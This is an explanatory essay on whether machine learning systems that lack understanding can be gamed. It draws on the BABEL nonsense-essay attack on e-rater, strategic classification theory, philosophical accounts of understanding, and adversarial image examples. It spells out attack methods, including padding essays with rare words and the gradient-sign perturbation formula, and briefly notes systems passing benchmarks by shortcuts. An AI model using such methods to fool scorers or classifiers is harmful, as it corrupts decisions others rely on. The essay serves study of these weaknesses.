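# Can machine learning systems that do not understand their data avoid being gamed?

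## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Machine learning is the practice of building programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. Such programs now mark essays, filter mail, label photographs and answer questions in fluent prose. Critics complain that the programs pick up patterns in data without understanding what the data mean, so anyone who learns which patterns count can exploit them. There is also a more philosophical dispute about whether a program could ever understand meaning at all. Automated essay scoring is a good first example of the exploitation problem, because the scoring method is simple enough to explain in a paragraph and the best-known attack on it worked very well.

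### An essay scorer and a nonsense generator

Ellis Batten Page developed the first essay-scoring programs in the 1960s. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces the whole method to a distinction that Page drew in 1966, between the quality an examiner cares about, such as good diction, and something a computer can count in its place, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. The usual term for the countable thing is a proxy. E-rater, the scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to American graduate schools, works with proxies of this sort. Version 2 took "lexical complexity" from the rarity of an essay's words and their average length in letters. It took "development" and "organization" from the number of discourse units, roughly paragraphs, and their average length.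 A linear regression then added everything up:

score = c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a measured feature of the essay, each w is the weight on that feature, and c is a constant. The weights come from a large set of essays that human readers have already marked. A fitting procedure picks the weights and the constant that bring the sum as close as possible to the readers' marks. No term in the formula represents what the essay argues. A feature also adds the same amount to the score whatever the reason for its value, so a long word raises the score whether or not the sentence needed it. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the books on their walls, which usually works but can fail when an interior decorator bought the books by the foot.

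Perelman had directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2014, he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL, over four weekly meetings. It turns one to three keywords into about 500 words of mostly grammatical but meaningless text, full of rare vocabulary and connecting phrases. The sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration" comes from a BABEL essay that received 6 out of 6.

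All four scoring engines the team could access gave BABEL's output high marks. The fullest record is for e-rater, because ETS sold the public practice GRE tests that the program marked. Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator* lists the results for 38 essays, of which sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. Length helped a great deal. Fourteen of the sixteen top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. The automatic comments included praise for a "clear and insightful position on the issue". Another essay, at 1,071 words, scored zero, with a notice that it was too long to mark accurately.

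ETS did not dispute the weakness. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated over 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 real examination questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version, with added measures of coherence and grammar, lowered the marks on three of the five examination tasks but barely changed them on the other two. The researchers therefore trained a separate program to distinguish BABEL essays from students' essays, using features e-rater already computed. It classified all of about 41,000 test essays correctly. On 434,656 essays from real examinations, it flagged fewer than 100, nearly all of which human readers had already marked as unscorable or given a 1. The researchers also pointed out that in high-stakes examinations a human reads the essay too, and that ETS typically discards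 e-rater's score when it is far from the human's. Cahill and colleagues obtained a patent on the detector in December 2023.

The detector succeeded because every BABEL essay scored higher than any student essay on e-rater's measure of vocabulary sophistication. The scoring formula had rewarded these extreme values and included no test for vocabulary use beyond what any student produces.

This reply deals with BABEL but little else. It does count against the crudest form of the critics' case, since ETS stopped the attack by adding another pattern-matcher, without giving its software any more understanding. But Cahill and colleagues say that the detector covers "just one type of gaming strategy", and they describe the cycle of exploit and patch as a common one. Perelman objects that they solved a problem nobody had, because no candidate can run BABEL in an examination room. Candidates can still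 memorise rare words and pad their essays.

The evidence on whether that works is mixed. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment in which researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms, and between 80 and 90 percent of the e-rater scores did not change. But Perelman cites an ETS finding that e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. The ETS researchers thought one possible cause was coaching schools that have students memorise long passages to reproduce in the test. If they were right, real candidates were already exploiting e-rater without a nonsense generator.

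### What a trained system does

E-rater's formula and the BABEL detector are small trained systems. Much larger ones have the same parts: a set of examples, a formula with adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs fit the examples. A system whose output is a category is called a classifier. The BABEL detector sorts essays into two categories, and a spam filter does the same with mail. An image classifier may have a thousand categories, from dog breeds to kitchen appliances. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of parameters or more, arranged in layers. Their designers do not choose features such as word length in advance. The network starts from raw pixels, and training determines which combinations of them matter.

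A language model is a neural network trained on text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the passage and repeats. Companies that sell chat assistants then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers.

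All these systems exploit statistical regularities, which are features of the data that occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, long words tend to accompany high marks, and talk of lottery winnings tends to accompany spam. Regularities can be as shallow as a letter count or as intricate as the grammar of a language. The fitting procedure uses whichever ones reduce the error on the training examples, and it has no separate test for whether a regularity is the reason an answer is right or merely tends to accompany it.

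### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A trained system's output depends on the statistical regularities that training picked out, and not on what the input means.
2. Regularity and meaning can part: there are inputs in which the pattern is present and the quality that it usually accompanies is missing.
3. Someone who stands to gain from a wrong output has a motive to look for such inputs, and will find one.
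4. So people can game the system, which is to say that they can change what it observes and get a better output without any improvement in the thing it is supposed to measure.

For e-rater in 2014, every step of the argument holds, and Perelman's marks confirm the conclusion. For other systems, some premises are stronger than others. Premise 1 is true of e-rater by construction, since anyone can check that argument is not on its list of features. Nobody wrote such a list for a large neural network, and the regularities it has learned might follow meaning so closely that the difference between the two matters little. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

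Premise 2 is easy to grant because it requires only that a pattern can fail. It would be true even if the pattern failed on just one input in a billion, of a kind that nobody could produce in practice.

Premise 3 depends on money and access as well as motive. Perelman could buy practice marks from e-rater and see how it scored what he submitted. Pearson, another testing company, refused him access to its own scoring engine, and Perelman reports that ETS later would give him further access only if it could review whatever he published. Keeping attackers away from a system makes the search in premise 3 slower and more expensive, but does not repair the system.

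The conclusion therefore has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some input exists that would fool the system. The strong version is that ordinary people can find such an input and that it is worth their effort to do so. Critics who want schools or hospitals to stop using a system usually need the strong version. They also tend to assume that a system that did understand its inputs would not have the problem. That may well be true, but none of the four steps supports it, so it needs separate evidence.

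People often combine this argument with a different claim, that systems of this kind could never understand anything, however well they performed. The best-known defender of that claim is the philosopher John Searle, who supports it with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. The two claims are logically separate. Someone can accept all four steps of the argument about today's systems and still expect a later system to understand what it processes. And even if Searle is right, it doesn't follow that anyone can fool the system into a wrong answer.

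### The charge against hand-written programs

Critics made a very similar charge against programs that did not learn from examples. In the 1970s and 1980s much of the effort in artificial intelligence went into expert systems, programs in which people wrote down a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, complained in a 1984 lecture that these systems were "brittle". In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used the word to mean that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limits. Later writers use it more broadly, for sharp failure on inputs that differ only slightly, or in ways that should not matter, from the ones a system was built for.

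McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, such as asking another question or recommending a drug. If the pattern matched the facts stored about the case, the program carried out the action. McCarthy reports that, within its field, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about level with specialists in bacterial disease.

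Outside that field, MYCIN's advice could be absurd. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. McCarthy remarks that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. A physician knows that the diarrhoea needs treatment as well. MYCIN could not represent the danger, because its rules could refer to such things as bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not to illness or death. The rules could not really refer to patients either, since the program collected facts about the case in hand and could not compare one patient's infection with another's.

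The physician who typed "cholera" into MYCIN wanted good advice and was not trying to game the program. An honest question slightly outside its range was enough to make it fail. The case shares with BABEL the gap that premise 2 describes. Following a rule that links a bacterium to a drug normally goes along with the patient's recovery, which is what matters, but here it did not. MYCIN's rules were written by hand, so learning from data cannot be the cause of the gap.

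In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of the same lecture, McCarthy insisted that the need for common sense was not a truism, and that MYCIN and the chess programs of the day did useful work without any. The physician using MYCIN was supposed to supply the common sense, and McCarthy thought it unclear whether the program needed some too. ETS similarly has a human read every GRE essay alongside e-rater.

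### The barrier of meaning

The phrase "barrier of meaning", which later critics took up, comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wrote in 1986, "I wonder whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning." Monti recounts in *The Unmeaning Machine* (2023) that Rota wrote the piece in memory of his friend Stanisław Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, and built it around a conversation they had on a walk in Santa Fe.

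*The Barrier of Meaning* (Durusau, 2014) reproduces a passage in which Ulam proposes a game of writing a dictionary of common words with definitions explicit enough to program. He says that however long you stare at the key in his hand, you will not learn that it is a key unless you already know how people use keys. Similarly, when you try to define what makes a man in a passing car a passenger, you end up describing his role in a situation, and the word loses its meaning without that situation. Ulam argues that people perceive functions while cameras register objects, and he therefore expected attempts to build machines that see by imitating cameras to fail.

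Neither man was thinking about cheats, but Ulam's point gives a deeper reason for premise 2 than the careless choice of a proxy. If being a key is a matter of use, then shape is only evidence that something is a key, and a program that has only shapes to go on will be wrong wherever an object's shape doesn't match its use. The weak spot is the assumption that the program has only shapes to go on. That was reasonable for a camera in 1986, but it is much less obviously reasonable for a system trained on billions of sentences about what people do with keys.

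By 2018 neural networks were matching people on some standard tests, but researchers were also showing how easily the networks could be fooled. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus as saying that image classifiers are fooled because "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole". In November 2018 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell borrowed Rota's phrase for the title of a New York Times article, "Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning". She argued that these programs are vulnerable to unexpected errors and to attack because they lack understanding. Perelman ends his paper on BABEL by citing both Rota and Mitchell.

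Mitchell's claim is causal, and it is stronger than the numbered argument. The month before, she had put it as a question to other researchers at a workshop she organised at the Santa Fe Institute with Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song. The thirty participants included roboticists, philosophers and students of animal behaviour. The organisers asked them whether a lack of understanding makes systems that learn from data susceptible to inputs designed to fool them, and whether anyone can defend against such attacks without giving the systems humanlike understanding. In her report on the workshop, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020), she is more cautious than in the article, writing that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the unreliability.

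One observation in the report bears on premise 3. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that the cases a system handles in use come from the same distribution as its training examples, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up with the same frequencies. Results on held-back test examples are a fair guide to later performance only while that assumption holds. An attacker tries to break it by seeking out cases that were rare in training. A high test score is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform when someone is trying to game it.

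The workshop reached no verdict on the central question. The participants shared the intuition that existing systems lacked humanlike understanding and that this limited their reliability, but Mitchell reports that they found "understanding" and "meaning" too ill-defined to settle the question. They instead listed what seems to accompany understanding in people and animals, such as models of cause and effect, the ability to apply a concept in a new situation, and knowledge of one's own thinking. One participant doubted that understanding is a single process and said that those who believe it is should have to show it with evidence about human minds.

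## What do "gamed" and "understand" mean here?

The participants in Mitchell's workshop could not agree on what "understanding" means, and "gaming" is also harder to define than it looks. If an essay-scoring program rewards long words, a candidate who replaces "use" with "utilise" throughout her essay to raise her score is gaming the program. A candidate who picks up long words by spending a year reading good prose also raises her score, but most people would say that she has become a better writer. Counting long words cannot distinguish these two cases, so a definition of gaming has to refer to something outside the program.

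### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists study such cases as strategic classification, the problem of designing a classifier that will judge people who know how it works and can change their data with some effort or expense. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses cause and effect to distinguish the two candidates.

Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Suppose the company's records show that contributors tend to be better engineers. Contributing might cause skill by teaching people to program, or skill might cause contributions because skilled people are more likely to contribute. The records could show the same correlation either way. But when applicants hear about the screening and start contributing more, the company gets better engineers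 only if contributing causes skill.

Miller and colleagues call a response to a classifier an improvement if it raises both the true quality and the classifier's output, and gaming if it changes only the output. They make this distinction exact with a causal model, which describes how variables affect one another and can be used to compute the results of interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value without changing how the other variables are determined. For example, an applicant who pads her list of contributions is intervening on one of her own features.

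The definition also needs an account of how people react. A person with features x, facing a classifier f, picks the action

a* = argmax over a of [ f(x + a) − c(a; x) ]

Here f(x + a) is the score she gets after changing her features by a, c(a; x) is what the change costs her, and "argmax" means the action that makes the difference between them as large as possible. Her new features, x + a*, are her best response, written Δ(x; f). The improvement that a classifier brings about is then

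I(f) = E[ Y after everyone has responded to f ] − E[ Y ]

where Y is the true quality and E is the average over the population. To find the first term, one takes each person's original features, works out her best response, and uses the causal model to compute what her Y would have been with the new features. If I(f) is greater than zero, Miller and colleagues say that the classifier incentivises improvement. Otherwise they say that it incentivises gaming.

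That "otherwise" covers many cases, including a classifier that nobody responds to. Because I(f) is an average, a classifier can score well on it even if a minority of people cheat. For a single person, the definition in the critics' argument is enough. She games the system if she changes what it observes and gets a better output without improving in quality.

Gaming in this sense is not necessarily wrong. Miller and colleagues note that people usually use the word from the point of view of whoever runs the system, and that some scholars defend gaming as a legitimate way for people to keep some control over decisions about them. For example, *Import AI 171* by Clark describes an "adversarial T-shirt" with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used kinds of person detector, with success rates of 65 and 79 percent. Wearing the shirt is gaming because it fools the detector while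 the wearer remains a person, but someone avoiding a surveillance camera may have good reasons to do so.

### The same classifier, three outcomes

It would be convenient if a classifier were safe whenever it used only features that cause the quality, and open to gaming whenever it used anything else. Miller and colleagues show with a small example that this rule fails. It has three variables. X is a cause of the true quality, Y is the quality itself, and Z is a consequence of it:

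X = U₁

Y = X + U₂

Z = Y + U₃

The U terms are independent random noise. In the hiring case, X could be hours of practice, Y skill, and Z the number of contributions, if we assume that skill leads to contributions but contributions do not improve skill. The classifier uses only Z, and its score rises one for one with Z. By the convenient rule, this classifier should be hopeless, because raising Z does not change Y.

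An applicant can change x by a₁ and z by a₂. The cost is

c = ½ (C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²)

The diagonal entries C₁₁ and C₂₂ of the cost matrix C set the cost of changing x alone and z alone. If the off-diagonal entry C₁₂ is negative, raising both together costs less than the sum of raising each alone, and if it is positive, raising both costs more. The example also requires the determinant, C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂², to equal 1, which keeps the answer short.

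The applicant maximises a₂ − c. Setting both derivatives to zero gives C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0 and C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1, and the solution is a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁. So the score goes up by C₁₁. Quality changes by the same amount as x, which means that I(f) = −C₁₂. Three matrices that meet the condition give very different results:

| Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Change in score | Change in true quality |
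|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25 and 1.25 | −0.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 1.25 and 1.25 | +0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

With the first matrix, applicants pad their lists and learn nothing, which is pure gaming. With the second, practice makes contributing easier, so lengthening the list with the least effort involves some real practice, and applicants become better engineers even though the classifier ignores practice. With the third, padding the list takes time away from practice, so applicants practice less and end up less skilled than they were before the company started screening.

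The second and third cases have the same classifier, the same causal relations and the same rise in scores, yet quality moves in opposite directions. Whether people will game a system therefore depends on what is easiest for them to do, as well as on which features the system uses. For e-rater, it depends on whether candidates can memorise rare words more easily than they can learn them by reading. If the ETS researchers were right about the coaching schools in mainland China, memorising is easier.

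### Designing against gaming

Suppose the company wants a classifier that will make its applicants better engineers. Miller and colleagues prove that finding one is at least as hard as causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables affect which.

The proof starts with a hypothetical procedure that takes data and a cost function and always either returns a classifier with I(f) above zero or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose two variables, A and B, are directly linked, but nobody knows which affects which. We can run the procedure to look for a classifier that will improve B, setting the costs so that people can change A for free but changing anything else costs more than it is worth. If A affects B, a suitable classifier exists and the procedure must return one. If B affects A, changing A cannot change B, so the procedure must report that no such classifier exists.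 The result therefore shows the direction of the link, and repeating the test for every linked pair shows all the directions. Observational data alone generally cannot determine these directions, so the procedure must have obtained causal knowledge some other way.

This assumes that whenever A affects B, some change to A would raise B on average. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption holds for a broad family of models. They also say that their theorems are "not hardness results per se". A company can still run experiments to find out what makes engineers better, but it can't expect to get the incentives right without some such knowledge.

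An owner who wants correct decisions and does not mind whether anyone improves can sometimes manage with much less understanding. Classical models of strategic classification assume that people's responses never change their true quality. Under that assumption, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) works out what the owner should do when the classifier adds up weighted features and accepts everyone above a threshold. Being accepted is worth β to each applicant, so nobody will spend more than β on raising their score. If feature j has weight wⱼ and costs αⱼ per unit to raise, the most anyone will add to their score is β times the largest value of wⱼ/αⱼ. The owner raises the threshold by exactly that amount.

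Suppose the pass mark is 60 and no applicant would find it worth buying more than 8 extra points. The owner raises the mark to 68. Everyone whose honest score was at least 60 will find it worth buying enough points to reach 68, and nobody else will, so the decisions are the same as if every applicant had been honest. The owner needs to know what extra points cost the applicants, but doesn't need to know what makes a good engineer.

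So a classifier can resist one kind of gaming without understanding what it classifies, at least when the assumptions are true. But the assumptions are demanding, because gaming must take the same money or effort for everyone. If rich applicants can buy 20 points and poor ones only 2, no single pass mark will correct for the difference. Qualified people also have to spend money or effort to get what they already deserved.

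Shrivastava and colleagues then drop the assumption that quality never changes. When there is a single feature, the best threshold lies between the honest one and the fully raised one, because some of the people who change their features to meet the threshold really have become better. They assume that the relation between features and quality stays the same after people change their features, so someone who acquires the features of a good engineer becomes as likely to be good as people who had them all along. That may be fair for coursework or training, but it is wrong for long words in essays, because adding them with a thesaurus doesn't make a candidate a better writer.

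The way people respond to a formula can also reveal which features matter. In *Gaming Helps!*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university whose records show that an applicant's school grades and the make of car the parents arrive in on visiting day both predict success there. Suppose that grades reflect a real cause of success and the car is only a stand-in for other advantages. If the admissions formula gives the car a lot of weight, families will rent expensive cars. The next year's data will contain many students with impressive cars and ordinary results, so the correlation will weaken, and a formula refitted to the new data will give the car less weight. If the formula rewards grades, students will study, and their later results will confirm the weight on grades. Bechavod and colleagues prove that in a simple linear model, repeated refitting eventually finds the right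 weight for every feature, given a suitable rule for choosing between formulas that fit equally well.

The people who game the formula are in effect running the experiments that the university needs. But the university has to see how the students turned out, and it will admit some of the wrong people while it learns. The method also fails against deceit. If applicants forge their grades, the data will include students with high grades who did not succeed, and the formula will wrongly drop grades.

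### Honest errors, shifts and inflated test scores

Several other failures resemble gaming. MYCIN's advice on cholera, for example, was wrong, but nobody had set out to cause the error. The practical difference is how often a flaw causes harm. A flaw that honest users encounter once in a million cases will do harm about that often, but if someone discovers it and can profit from it, they may exploit it every day.

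Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, is a wider category than gaming. A classifier's accuracy can drop with nobody trying to fool it, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a disease spreads to a younger population. Gaming causes a shift too, as Shrivastava and colleagues point out, because applicants who respond to a classifier no longer resemble the ones in its training data. But this shift depends on the classifier. Retraining the hospital's system on images from the new scanner does not make the scanner change again, whereas applicants change their behavior again in response to a retrained classifier.

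People also speak of a system gaming its own tests, which makes a researcher's measurement of the system wrong. Mitchell reports that programs soon beat people on SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about short texts, partly by what one workshop participant called "cheap tricks". The Winograd schemas, another test, were designed specifically to exclude such tricks, but later researchers found that statistical programs could exploit subtle biases in them. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right.

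Chen, Grimm and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law in *Machine understanding*. The law says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Training and competition between researchers can both push a system towards shortcuts, with no outsider involved. The resulting score is weak evidence that the system has the skill, and if the system goes into use, its shortcuts are an obvious place to look for ways to game it.

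### Two senses of "understand"

Chen and colleagues offer two programs for testing what people mean by "understand". Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, stores a table of real measurements. The second, EQUATION, computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On some test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION gets 76 percent, because the measurements include the effect of air resistance and the formula does not. Which program understands falling objects better?

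LOOK-UP is a problem for anyone who equates understanding with the test score. Most people will want to say that EQUATION is the one that understands, and there are two ways to defend that. Model-based accounts, as Chen and colleagues call them, point to what is inside the system, since the formula represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. Ability-based accounts point to a wider range of performance. A table with entries for 2 and 3 seconds gives no answer for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres.

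Both defences are about functional understanding, the ability to track what things depend on and to use that knowledge correctly in new cases. A program can have this ability to some degree, and researchers can test for it.

Other people use "understand" to mean intrinsic understanding, which is having states that mean something to the system itself. In Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Searle argues that nobody in the room understands the messages in this sense, however good the answers are, and that no program can have such states merely by running.

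Chen and colleagues describe two extra requirements that people sometimes place on understanding. One is conscious experience. In an example they take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is, meaning that she hasn't experienced it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding needs consciousness, and Chen and colleagues note that there is no accepted way to measure conscious experience. The other requirement is a suitable history. An image classifier's "class 949" is connected to strawberries because the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries. This kind of connection, between a symbol or an internal state and the thing it is about, is called grounding.

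Only the functional sense of understanding is directly relevant to gaming, because gaming is defined only by what a system observes, what it outputs and the quality its owners want to measure. If two systems gave the same output for every input, the same tricks would work on both, even if only one had an inner life. Mitchell's suggestion that a lack of understanding makes programs easy to fool can therefore explain something only if it refers to functional understanding.

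### What functional understanding might consist of

Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do, since people often have the feeling about things they turn out not to understand. Yet it was once common to think of understanding as little more than this feeling, a psychological by-product of explanation. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt* opens with that older view. Philosophers have since proposed several replacements, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) sorts the main ones into four groups. All four fit what we want from a doctor who understands a disease.

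On causal accounts, understanding means knowing what would happen if things were different, so she can tell which changes would alter the course of the disease and which would only alter how the chart looks. A second group of accounts treats understanding as a kind of control. She can use what she knows, and still use it correctly when a case is new or described in unfamiliar terms. A third group treats understanding as coherence, so that what she says about the diagnosis fits with what she says about complications and treatment. A fourth treats it as compression, meaning that she has replaced a long list of separate cases with something shorter from which she can recover them.

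Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the last idea an exact form that does not depend on anything human. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a pattern in data is real if some finite description of it is shorter than listing the data one by one and also supports predictions clearly better than chance. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of a thing when it has an internal model that tracks real patterns in the thing, has states connected to the thing by stable rules, and yields reliable predictions. A program that has only memorised its training data does not compress it, and so understands nothing. A system understands more when its model captures dependencies more compactly and its predictions hold in a wider range of conditions.

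E-rater is an awkward case for an account based on compression alone. Its short list of weights predicted human readers' marks far better than chance, so it had captured a real pattern in Dennett's sense, yet BABEL fooled it. Freeborn can reply that e-rater had only a very low degree of understanding, because its predictions failed as soon as conditions changed. That seems right, but the reply relies on dependence and changed conditions, which brings it close to the causal account.

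The causal account matters most for gaming because a person who games a system intervenes on a feature, changing it without changing the quality. To discount that change, the system would need to predict how the intervention would affect the quality. Even that might not be enough, since the system may have no other evidence of the quality than a feature people can fake. There are also theorems on whether a system that copes with many kinds of change must have learned a causal model.

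Understanding comes in degrees on all of these accounts, which is one of the usual grounds for distinguishing it from knowledge. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the question of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who answers that the Sun's gravity keeps it going round counts as understanding in a classroom but not in a university seminar, where the standard is higher, and a student who does well in the seminar might not count as understanding among astrophysicists. Similarly, a child who has heard from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire knows why the house burned down, but may be unable to explain how wiring starts fires. Wei builds a formal logic with numbered levels of understanding, in which meeting a higher standard implies meeting the lower ones. The logic does not fix what makes one standard higher than another, which depends on the subject.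 So a claim that a program "understands" medicine, or doesn't, is incomplete without a stated standard.

The 2018 workshop's list of what accompanies understanding, as Mitchell reports it, is longer and less tidy than the philosophers' four groups. Besides the items already mentioned, it includes:

- core knowledge, present at birth or soon after, of how objects behave and what other people want
- active perception, in which an animal looks for the information it lacks instead of waiting for input
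- a body, and the experience of acting with it
- an evolutionary history that shaped the brain's way of representing the world

One participant proposed a test for the concept of jumping. The machine should jump when told to, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are near. This is a good test of functional understanding because each part uses the concept in a new way, so a trick that works for one part is unlikely to work for the rest. A body and an evolutionary history, by contrast, may explain how animals come to understand things, but the workshop did not show that they are necessary for the same abilities, and Mitchell describes the ideas about embodiment as controversial.

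### Could researchers do without the word?

Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, thought much of this effort was misdirected. He called terms like "understand" suitcase words, because people pack so many meanings into them. In 1980 he wrote that notions such as "believe", "know" and "mean" were useful in daily life but seemed "too coarse to support powerful theories". He saw them as first steps towards better concepts, which he expected research on minds and machines to supply.

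In 2019, after a public argument about whether machines understand, the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich recommended pursuing the science "without engaging in debates about what counts as 'genuine' understanding". In the post, which Clark quotes, he asked researchers to decide which capabilities they want systems to have in 5, 10 or 50 years, work towards those, and stop dismissing their own successes as fake.

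Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who have to rely on these systems can't easily set the question aside. They imagine a doctor who has asked a language model about a puzzling patient and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. She tries to decide without using the concept of understanding. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because it applies equally to the model's good answers and its ludicrous ones. Calling the model a pattern-matcher doesn't help either, unless she knows whether it matches patterns in how the disease produces its symptoms or patterns in how medical words tend to appear together.

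So she looks at the model's record and finds that it scored 95 percent on a benchmark of diagnoses. But a model that relied heavily on shortcuts could have earned the same score. She could look only at the model's results for patients like this one, but which patients are like him depends on what is wrong with him, which is what she was trying to find out.

She is left asking how the model produced the answer. Would the answer have changed if the disease had been different? Would it stay the same if the wording changed? Is it consistent with the model's answers about treatment? Has the model learned a general rule or only stored some cases? These questions restate the four accounts of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann's reintroduction argument is that anyone who tries to sort reliable outputs from unreliable ones ends up bringing the concept of understanding back "in all but name".

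Machine-learning researchers' habits partly support them. Freeborn observes that researchers often avoid the word "understand" as too vague, then carry on the same dispute by asking whether a network generalises or merely memorises. That question also needs care, because a network's ability to memorise its data evidently doesn't show that it succeeds by memorising. Freeborn cites experiments from 2017 in which networks with millions of parameters learned completely random labels without error, although networks of the same kind did well on new examples when the labels were real.

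The argument is weaker for routine work. An insurer with thousands of claims can rely on a model's track record without asking how the model reaches its answers, as long as next year's claims resemble last year's. Gaming removes that option, because claimants who learn how the model works will change what they submit, and the track record comes from claims made before that change. The insurer then has to ask which of the model's cues people can fake, which is a question about what depends on what.

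Dietterich could accept most of this. In the same post he wanted researchers to measure objectively how their systems "do and do not understand" their users and the wider world, so he objected only to the word "genuine" and not to the functional concept. The reintroduction argument does not justify that word, since none of the doctor's questions is about whether the model's states mean anything to the model. The remaining dispute is whether tests of capability can answer her questions or whether someone has to examine the model's internal workings, as Queloz and Beckmann believe.

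## What do fooled image classifiers and Go programs show?

People picked e-rater's features by hand, but an image network learns its features in training. By 2013 such networks had the best results on standard tests of object recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes people could hardly see could still make these networks misclassify a picture. The features they had learned were therefore not tied closely enough to what a picture shows to prevent the networks from being fooled.

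### How a small change flips an answer

The researchers took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce that label. They succeeded with every network and every picture they tried. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every one "ostrich". The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input that someone has altered to make a system err, in a way that should not change the correct answer.

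Random changes do much less damage than tailored ones. Szegedy and colleagues tailored changes to images of handwritten digits that made the classifier get every image wrong. When they instead added random noise about sixteen times as large, the classifier was still right about half the time, even though the digits had become hard for a person to read.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum like e-rater's, with a picture's n pixel values as the features. An attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, she adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, so the total is

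change in score = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. To lower the score, she does the reverse.

Suppose a positive score means "cat", a negative one means "dog", and a photograph of a cat scores 5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A thumbnail of 10 by 10 pixels in three colours has 300 values, so she can lower its score by only 0.01 × 0.01 × 300 = 0.03, too little to change the label. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so she can lower its score by 12, to −7, and the classifier labels the cat a dog, although no single value has changed more than in the thumbnail. If she chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the larger picture's score would typically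 move by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √120,000, or 0.035.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real classifier of the same simple type, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Changing each of the 784 pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99 percent. People can still read the altered digits easily.

A neural network is not a single weighted sum, but calculus gives the nearest thing to one. For each pixel, a computer can work out how fast the network's error would rise if that pixel's value went up. The attacker then moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction:

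η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the picture, J is the measure of error used in training, ∇ₓJ lists how fast J changes with each pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. With an ε too small for an ordinary image file to record, this change made a classifier label a picture of a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. On pictures of digits, one small network got 89.4 percent of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

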